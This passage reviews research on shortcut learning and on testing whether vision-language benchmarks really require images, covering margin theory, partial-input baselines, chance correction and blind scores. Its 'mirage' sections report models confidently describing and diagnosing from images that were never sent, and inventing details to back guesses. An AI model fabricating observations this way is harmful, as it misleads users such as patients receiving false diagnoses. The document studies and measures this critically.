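Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, however large they already are. If a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, continued training with gradient descent gradually moves it toward the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

The intended feature needs a weight of 1 to do that, whose square is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01. That weight misclassifies the tenth of the examples in which the shortcut is wrong, but with hundreds of random numbers per example, the model can memorise these exceptions by giving small weights to the noise. Puli and colleagues proved that a max-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions are few enough,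 the shortcut is large enough and there is enough noise. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, when people usually worry less about overfitting.

They also proved that if a linear model on this data has fewer weights than examples and gives every example the same margin, it must use only the perfect feature. A shortcut can't produce equal margins, because it helps on some examples and hurts on others. So they changed the loss to discourage margins beyond a certain size. They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the model had to recognise blond hair and could use gender as a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, depending on the version of the loss.

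This supports the margin explanation, but the baseline is sensitive to training settings. Pezeshki and colleagues got only 40.35% accuracy on the rarest group, blond men, with ordinary training on CelebA. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone could shift the worst group's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They think large values of both help by keeping margins from growing.

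### Where the explanations compete

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. Simplicity bias also can't explain their experiment, where both features were equally simple. They object similarly to gradient starvation because their data violates an assumption in its proof. Yet the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation also works on that data. Puli and colleagues say it works because it evens out the margins.

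In the stars and moons example, the location rule has to combine height and left-right position, but it is linear for a network that receives pixels, because the network can add up the white pixels in the two "star" quarters and subtract those in the two "moon" quarters. Counting all the white pixels is also linear, so the number of straight pieces doesn't explain why the fully connected network learns location. The location rule's larger margin does give a reason. Under that rule, a star's score is its size and a moon's score is minus its size, while under the counting rule their scores differ only by the difference in their sizes.

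Wide margins can't be the whole explanation either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data in which most examples form clusters around the shortcut. The networks learned the features of the larger clusters faster, and those features still had more influence after training. The researchers derived this for squared error rather than cross-entropy, and found that the imbalance in influence could persist even with a penalty that controls margins. The imbalance depended on how spread out each cluster was, and it disappeared when the clusters were very tight.

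Hermann and colleagues also found linear models almost unbiased, while Puli and colleagues found them badly biased. Differences in the data could explain this apparent conflict. In the first study, neither feature was perfectly predictive, so a model couldn't keep widening its margins on every example. In the second, a perfectly predictive feature and plenty of noise allowed it to.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete account of training from start to finish. The intended rule in their data is "exclusive or" (XOR), meaning the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone predicts it. A third input is a shortcut that usually equals the label. They trained a two-layer nonlinear network on this data using SGD with cross-entropy loss.

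When the intended rule is XOR and a shortcut is right on most examples, learning provably goes through phases. At first the network's response to both features can grow, but the shortcut has a large head start and grows exponentially. The network's output soon depends on the shortcut alone. Margins then become large on the majority of examples, where the shortcut is right, which suppresses learning of XOR. The network ends up almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the exceptions, even after seeing enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

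This partly answers the complaint that simplicity bias covers only early training. It also makes the explanations seem more compatible, since the network learns the simple feature first, and the large margins from that feature then leave little gradient for learning the other one. But the proof requires examples that contradict the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations where a large enough fixed share of examples contradicted the shortcut, the network eventually learned XOR, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate group of units.

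The two-feature example shows why exceptions can have such an effect. After one update, an ordinary example's contribution to the next weight change is scaled by 0.007. The contribution of an example in which the first feature was wrong would be scaled by 0.98, about 147 times as much. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the same process in larger models. Once relying on the shortcut brings no further improvement, the exceptions dominate the updates, and capable models may then learn the intended rule.

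Batch size may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models training as a contest between a part of the network that uses the shortcut and a part that uses the intended feature. In this model, updates computed from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while updates from small random batches favour the intended feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. However, the mathematics assumes that the two parts have already formed, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the shortcut even though it was trained in batches.

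### What more data changes

Ignoring the image adds an average loss of I(A;V|Q) per question, which is the information the image gives about the answer beyond what the question gives. More data from the same distribution leaves this average unchanged but increases the total extra loss, which can change what a network learns. Ahmed and colleagues write that such data can't separate a model that uses the image from one that ignores it, which is true of the loss per question but not of the total.

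Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A learner pays once to describe its rule and then pays again for every example the rule predicts imperfectly:

total cost = cost of the rule + *N* × extra cost per example,

where *N* is the number of examples. A shortcut is cheap to describe, so it wins when *N* is small. A better rule wins once its savings on the examples cover its higher price.

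Suppose a rule that uses the image takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one that uses only the question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the image rule saves 1 bit per answer and makes up the difference after 10,000 questions. If "yes" is right 87% of the time, this takes about 18,000 questions, and at 98% it takes about 71,000. If the question's wording determines every answer, the image rule saves nothing, and no amount of data is enough.

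Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with an added colour and an added watermark. They predicted the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes. This agreement is a little less surprising because the predictions used measurements of how quickly a similar network learned each rule on its own. The real networks also switched gradually, using both features during the transition.

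More data could also lead networks to learn the shortcut. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but using them meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks did not use the watermarks when data was scarce, relied on shape with a moderate amount of data, and switched from shape to the watermarks when there was enough data to learn them. By the same reasoning, a larger collection of X-rays could give a network enough examples to learn subtle marks of a particular scanner.

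The effect of collecting more data depends on what the source contains. If the shortcut sometimes fails and the intended rule doesn't, more data adds exceptions to the shortcut, so memorising them gets harder and learning the intended rule becomes more worthwhile. If the shortcut never fails, as in the COVID-19 collection whose sick and healthy patients came from different places, more examples from the same places can't show that it's a shortcut. If the shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks, as the surgeon's ink around a suspicious lesion does, the best possible model for that source will use it, and more data brings training closer to that model.

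## Withholding part of the input to measure what a benchmark requires

How much a model's score drops when it ignores the image depends on how much the image adds to the question, which nobody knows in advance for a real benchmark. Researchers estimate this with a partial-input test, in which they withhold part of each example and see how well a model still does. They did this with the question-only networks on VQA v1 and the hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI.

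### Setting up the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the standard procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester keeps only part of the input in every training and test example, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. A score well above chance means that the remaining part contains cues to the answer.

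The result can depend on which part of the input is kept. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish vision-language benchmark, describes one test without the image and another without the question. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) give good reasons to run both. They examined benchmarks that use unanswerable questions to test whether a vision-language model recognises when an image lacks the information it needs. For each benchmark, they trained a small classifier to predict whether a question was answerable. The classifier received either the question or the image, as represented inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model.

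The benchmark TUBench includes questions about tables, and its makers blanked out cells to make some of them unanswerable. The classifier was right 50.0% of the time when given only the question, the same as guessing, and 99.7% of the time when given only the image. A model could therefore pass by looking for blank cells, without checking whether the question needed them. In one part of another benchmark, MM-UPD, the makers removed answer options. The classifier could detect this from the text 99.8% of the time but learned nothing useful from the image. Across all of MM-UPD, it was right 90.2% of the time from the text alone.

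Testers must also choose whether to train a model on the reduced examples, which finds more of the cues, or only prompt one. With large vision-language models, they usually remove the image from the prompt, ask the same question, and call the result the blind score.

Prompting takes fewer resources, but a model may refuse to answer a question about a missing image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark. Without the images, the share of responses from which a program could extract no answer rose from 10.3% to 67.5% for gpt-5-nano, but only from 0% to 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. Refusing is reasonable, but counting refusals as wrong lowers the score without images and makes the benchmark seem to depend more on its images than it does.

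### Correcting for chance

Dividing a model's blind score by its score with images can be badly misleading because the ratio counts lucky guesses. On MMVP, a benchmark whose questions have two options each, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 66.0% with the images and 50.0% without them. By this ratio, the model kept 76% of its ability without the images, but 50% is the score expected from random guessing.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract the chance score from both numbers:

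chance-corrected blind retention = (blind − chance) / (sighted − chance),

where "sighted" means with the image. For multiple-choice questions, they take chance to be the average of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. For questions that a model answers in its own words, they take it to be zero. A retention of 1 means that removing the image cost the model nothing, and 0 means that the model fell to chance.

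They calculated both measures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on several benchmarks. These are the results for multiple-choice questions, with the scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Sighted | Blind | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
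| MathVista | 72.5 | 51.2 | 33.2 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The model's blind score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, was only 3.2 points above chance, compared with 11.6 points for its sighted score. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, its blind score was 13.4 points above chance and its sighted score was 20.5 points above. The raw ratios of blind to sighted score are almost the same for the two benchmarks because they don't correct for chance, which is much higher on BLINK, where many questions have only two or three options. The 95% intervals for the corrected ratios are wide (0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse), but they don't overlap.

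The correction depends on using the right chance level. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions, the model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. If chance is set at 50%, retention is −0.26, so the model needed the images for everything it got right beyond guessing. If chance is set at zero, as it would be for free-form answers, retention is 0.79. The first figure is clearly the sensible one here, but a program that misclassifies the questions as free-form would report the second.

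Calculating chance by dividing equally among the options also ignores that some answers are more common than others. He and Chen's classifier predicted answerability on a third benchmark, UNK-VQA, with 54.0% accuracy from the question alone. This is above the 50% expected from guessing between two options, but no better than always answering "unanswerable", which is correct for 54.3% of the questions. Researchers looking for cues in the wording should subtract the score from always giving the most common answer. Those who want to know how much of a score requires the image may prefer not to, since always giving the most common answer doesn't require the image either.

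The retention ratio becomes unstable when the score with images is close to chance. On multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, a training collection, InternVL3-9B beat chance by only 2.6 points with the images. Its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance even with the images, so its retention is undefined.

Even a stable retention figure depends on both the model and the benchmark. If a better model scored 80% on MathVerse with the images and the same 39.4% without them, its retention would be 13.4/54, or 0.25, on the same questions. Comparing benchmarks by retention therefore makes sense only for the same model, and a low figure for a strong model doesn't mean that weaker models get their points from the images.

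A model can also do equally well on a single question with and without its image by chance, so equal results don't show that the question doesn't need the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 55.4% on MMStar with images and 26.1% without them. If its answers without images had nothing to do with the questions, it would still be right both times on 14% of them and wrong both times on 33%, so nearly half would seem not to need their images.

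Degtiarev and colleagues allowed for this in their audit of MMStar, a benchmark meant to contain only questions that require the image. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was the same with and without the image on 303 of the 1,500 questions, or 20.2%. They then shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, which gave an average of 17.0%. No shuffle reached 20.2%, so the 3.2-point difference is more than chance would explain, but it is a small part of the original figure. On 164 of the 303 questions, every model was wrong both times, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest for mathematics and for science and technology, where a model might already know the answer.

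### Training on the test set

A blind prompt doesn't reveal patterns that a model hasn't yet learned, and the standard partial-input test needs a training set, which most benchmarks for large vision-language models don't have. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose using the test itself for training, as an audit that designers run before releasing a benchmark. They don't recommend training the models under evaluation this way.

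Their Test-set Stress-Test randomly divides a benchmark's questions into five parts. Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, trains on the questions, options and right answers from four parts and is scored on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. The researchers then subtract Qwen2-7B's score from before this training. The difference estimates how much a model can learn from the benchmark's text beyond what it already knew.

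For multiple-choice questions, the Qwen2-7B score is the average probability that the model gave to the right option. For numerical questions, it gives partial credit for close answers. Brown and colleagues also report GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on the multiple-choice questions without images, which isn't directly comparable:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
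|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench contains questions about objects and distances in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer. Both generate many similar questions from templates, and the answers follow patterns that Brown and colleagues call statistical shortcuts. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42.

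They contrast these with knowledge-based shortcuts, which rest on what a language model learned in pretraining, the general training it gets before being adapted to particular tasks. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it because most refrigerators are roughly the same height. MMMU, which has exam-style questions from many subjects, seems to contain mostly this kind of shortcut. Training Qwen2-7B on its text did not improve the model's score, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions blind. Blind scores on MMMU also rose with the size of the language model inside a vision-language model, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat.

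Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would have looked equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training exposed a difference, raising the score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A model may learn these patterns from its training data, even though it never gets the answers to the other test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 questions about other rooms, and trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who saw only the first number would probably have taken it as progress in spatial reasoning.

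The two kinds of shortcut are harder to separate in practice than in definition. When Brown and colleagues used a simpler model with hand-chosen features, the best predictor of an object's size in VSI-Bench was by far the average size of that kind of object in the training questions. But a language model may already have learned roughly how big a dishwasher is from pretraining. If training on the benchmark only teaches it to give that size in the expected form, the gain will look statistical even though the knowledge was already there. Answer format also mattered on CV-Bench, where many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter. The researchers gave those answers the credit for a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the extra points would have reflected only the answer format.

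Other details of the method also affect the gain. On CV-Bench, it varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run. On MMMU, scoring by accuracy instead of probability changed it from −0.7 to +5.4, about the same as on MMStar. Random division also puts questions about the same room into different parts, so a model could learn facts about the room from one question and use them on another. This mattered little for Qwen2-7B, whose gain on VSI-Bench was still 17.0 points when all the questions about a room were kept together.

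### Cues that the test can miss

A low partial-input score can come from a model too weak to find the cue. Qwen3-4B learned to pick many of the right answers on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a smaller and older model, on benchmarks with ten options per question, its training loss didn't fall at all. Anyone who had used only DeBERTa might have concluded that the options in MMLU-Pro contain no cues to the right answer.

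Even a stronger model can't detect a cue from one part of the input if the cue lies in the combination of both parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI's sentence pairs. Each premise got A, C or E, and each hypothesis got B, D or F. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, and A with D neutral. The other six combinations were assigned so that each code word appeared with all three labels and revealed nothing by itself. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words alone.

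They also looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A version of BERT that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Without the extra word the model guessed entailment, and with it the model correctly chose contradiction, presumably because children who face a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling. The word does provide some evidence about the scene, but using it this way is very different from comparing two sentences.

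For the same reason, passing a test is weak evidence for a benchmark if its makers used that test to build it. He and Chen made their own set of unanswerable questions, VAD-R. Their classifier scored 48.2% on it from the question alone and 47.6% from the image alone, about what guessing would give. But they had already used a classifier of the same design to remove questions whose wording gave the answer away, so the low question-only score shows that the removal worked against that kind of classifier. The low image-only score is better evidence, because they hadn't filtered the images in the same way.

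### Cues that a full model may not use

A high partial-input score shows that a benchmark contains cues, but a model given the whole input may not depend on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain a giveaway. A person who sees only the part with the giveaway has to use it, but one who sees the whole example may still learn the task properly.

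They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. It scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They picked 300 examples that simpler models had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or by looking only at words and short phrases. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox through a green field, but followed from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

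A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label every time and score 0%. RoBERTa scored about 73% on average, so it was clearly using the premise. Its lowest score was 42%, on examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. The drop from 91% may partly reflect reliance on artefacts, though the rewritten examples may also have been harder. A model that used only words and short phrases from both sentences scored 16%, so the rewriting probably didn't add easy new cues.

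Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is only a warning sign. It can be misleading if the model reconstructed the missing question, as LLaMA-2 sometimes did on ARC. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* recommends reading the model's written reasoning to tell such cases from shallow guesses.

Deleting the premise from the input of a model trained on both sentences is also inconclusive. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that the model has never trained on incomplete examples, so its answer may reflect only how it reacts to strange input. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, raise the same objection to removing images or sound from the input of current models, so they damage the input instead, while keeping it recognisable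 to people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on their questions fell from 84.2% to 73.6% when they added heavy noise to the pictures, but didn't fall when they lowered the resolution. The drop with noise suggests the model used the pictures, although heavy noise is itself fairly unusual input.

Elazar and colleagues replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should almost always be labeled "neutral", so a model that keeps its original answer of "entailment" or "contradiction" is probably relying on the hypothesis alone. On MultiNLI, models changed between 47% and 82% of their "entailment" and "contradiction" answers. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where a swapped passage should make the question unanswerable, they changed about 98% or more of their answers.

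The results matched Srikanth and Rudinger's warning, because the size of the cue in the data didn't predict how much models relied on it. Partial-input models beat the most common answer by 20 to 30 points on MultiNLI and by 32 to 71 points on the reading tests, yet the full models relied far more on the whole input on the reading tests than on MultiNLI. A model that only checks whether two sentences share words would also pass the swap test easily. The test doesn't work on SNLI, whose captions are so alike that a random premise is often relevant to the hypothesis. That makes it hard to compare these results directly with RoBERTa's.

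Swapping the images sometimes confirms that a model barely uses them. *NepOOC-M* (2026) describes a Nepali and English benchmark for detecting captions that misrepresent their images. One model combining an image network with a multilingual version of BERT scored 94.6 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the labels, and the text part alone scored 94.7. Giving the trained combined model the wrong images, or plain black ones, changed at most one of its 228 answers in each training run.

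## Current vision-language models tested without images

Removing the image from a question tests whether a current vision-language model notices that the image is missing and how often it answers correctly anyway. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured both for leading commercial models of 2025. The paper calls a reply a "mirage" if it describes an image nobody supplied and shows no doubt about it.

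### Describing pictures that nobody sent

The researchers compiled 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to the models with no picture attached. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither. It does not measure accuracy, since no answer could be right without a picture.

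Every model tested without images, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged more than 60%. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and adding such an instruction raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Asadi and colleagues also found that models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces that evaluators use. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of that difference. The published rates therefore reflect how models behave in evaluation programs better than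 how they behave in chat products.

If a medical image fails to upload, a model's false description of it could do harm. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

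Models released in 2026 also rarely mention a missing image. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports 28 runs on 1,116 science questions without their images, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 9.2% of the 31,248 responses explicitly acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing. The other 90.8% includes replies that picked an answer without describing any picture, so it isn't a mirage rate.

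### Correcting the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues' second measure is the mirage score, a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They calculated it for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three general. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. They also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

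Ye and colleagues replaced the mirage score, a raw ratio, with chance-corrected blind retention because the raw ratio includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about radiology images, so a model could score about 50% by guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, which makes it possible to apply the correction. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%) without the images and 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 63%.

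The corrected figure depends on how many options the questions had. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four per question. According to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, the four-option version is only for comparison. The official score averages two harder versions, one that usually has ten options and one that shows the whole question as a picture. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten, so GPT-5.1's retention is either

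(47.9 − 24.9) / (76.0 − 24.9) = 0.45

or

(47.9 − 12.8) / (76.0 − 12.8) = 0.56.

If the blind score came from the four-option version and the 76.0% came from the harder versions, the true figure would be below 0.45, because the model would presumably score above 76.0% with images and only four options.

The table applies the same correction to all nine pairs, using 24.9% as chance for MMMU-Pro. MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five options, so chance is 20%. Accuracies are in per cent:

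| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63% | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73% | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55% | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 0.31 |
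| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71% | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 0.25 |

Even before the correction, these counts don't support the claim about every model and benchmark. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's blind score of 37.9%, and on MicroVQA they added 36.7 points to 32.1%. If only the part of the blind score above chance counts, the claim holds for five of the nine pairs. Still, these models got between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance accuracy on three respected benchmarks without seeing the images.

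### Benchmarks where blind models do badly

Other benchmarks give very different results with newer models. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 96 questions from each of ten existing benchmark sets and reduced every question to two options, so chance was 50%. They gave these 960 questions to 20 models, with the images and then without. (Models that can't run without an image got a plain grey one.) Accuracy was 57–94% with the images and 49–60% without. Here are four of the models:

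| Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 93.5 | 55.2 | 59% | 0.12 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | 88.4 | 54.3 | 61% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 87.0 | 59.6 | 69% | 0.26 |
| CLIP-B/16 (2021) | 57.3 | 48.6 | 85% | −0.19 |

CLIP has the highest mirage score of the four models because it is the worst at the task. Even with the images, it barely beat guessing, so removing them hardly changed its accuracy. The two 2026 models kept only about a tenth of their above-chance accuracy without the images.

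The type of question probably explains much of the contrast with MMMU-Pro. Most HumanVQA questions are about what is in a particular picture or how its parts are arranged, and general knowledge helps little with those. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM require expert knowledge, which a large language model has whether or not it gets the image.

Scores without images can be even lower when models have to answer in their own words. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion written for that question. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

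Even the 6.6% is mostly luck, since GPT-6 Astra tried each question three times without the image or video and passed all three times on only 4 of the 522. Guo and colleagues found that its passes were concentrated on questions with two possible answers, where it chose one and made up details to support it. A model can therefore describe things it hasn't seen and still get a very low blind score, so the mirage rate and the mirage score need to be measured separately.

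Models can still score well without images when the questions are free-form. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes three models answering questions about three-dimensional scenes without the images. In one task, all three answered "0" every time and were right 51% of the time. In another, they answered "3" every time and were right 43% of the time. Ye and colleagues set chance at zero for free-form questions, which would count these constant guesses as better than chance.

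How much images help can vary just as much within one benchmark. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports results for GLM-5.2, a language model to which researchers added vision. On the accounting questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, images raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. On the art questions, its accuracy was 63.3% without images and 56.7% with them. These percentages fit 30 questions per subject, so the drop in art may be only two questions.

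A small gain from images can also mean that a model sees poorly. GLM-5.2 was trained only on single images. On tasks that required comparing several images, it scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them. The scoring program could not find a readable answer in 44.5% of its replies with the images, compared with 1.7% without them. These tasks may well require visual abilities that the model didn't have.

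### Telling a model to guess

The wording of the prompt affects blind accuracy as well as the mirage rate. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. In the ordinary prompt, they told the model to answer from the image. In the other, they added that the image had been removed and told the model to make its best guess and give a reason.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when it was told to guess than when it was given the ordinary prompt. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the ordinary prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in 5, and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image can use hidden patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess.

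That is only one possible explanation. The added instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have changed the answers, and the comparison covers a single model. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark's makers may miss questions that a model can answer without images if they look for them by telling a model to guess. According to Asadi and colleagues, the makers of MicroVQA used this approach to remove language shortcuts, and GPT-5.1 still got 43.8% of the benchmark's questions right with the ordinary prompt and no images.

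Adding a sentence that named the benchmark also raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the patterns of particular datasets, partly from test questions that leaked into their training data. Some of the blind accuracy may therefore come from memory rather than from clues in the question that would help a model seeing it for the first time.

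### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To find out how much a model could learn from a benchmark's text, Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images and that came out about nine months before the benchmark. They trained it on 100,000 of the public training questions, with the answers but no X-rays.

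On the benchmark's private test set, this model outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison. It also beat radiologists, who could see the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. The researchers couldn't distinguish some of its explanations from the reference explanations. A convincing explanation of an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

This model had learned from the benchmark's own questions and the radiologists had not, as was also the case when a question-only network beat people on VQA v1. The result shows that ReXVQA's text contains many clues to the answers, and that a model can beat radiologists on the benchmark without being able to read X-rays. It doesn't show that the larger models had learned the same clues, and their lower scores suggest that they had learned them less well.

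### What a right answer without the image leaves open

Asadi and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. In their tests, images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 28 points, so models do use images at least sometimes.

A right answer to a single question without the image may just be luck. Suppose GPT-5.1 could reliably answer some of the four-option questions without the image and picked randomly on the rest. Then about 530 of its 829 right answers would come from questions it could reliably answer, and about 300 from chance.

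A model that can work out an answer from the text may also use the image when it has one. *MedQA-MM* (2026) measured how much each part of a medical question contributed to GPT-5.4's score. The model scored 32.1% from the answer options alone. Adding the image raised this by 20.2 points, and adding the question's text instead raised it by 29.5. With all three, the model scored 73.3%, so the image added only 11.7 points when the model already had the text. The image and the text evidently share some information, as one would expect if the text describes the patient's symptoms. Removing either one from the full question therefore lowers the score by less than adding it to the options alone raises it, even for a model that uses both.

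*PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two sizes of one model on PathVQA, a set of questions about images of diseased tissue. With images, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.6% and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.1%. Without images, they scored 62.1% and 86.2%. The larger version can answer many more of the questions from the text alone, but the scores don't show whether it relies less on the images when it has them.

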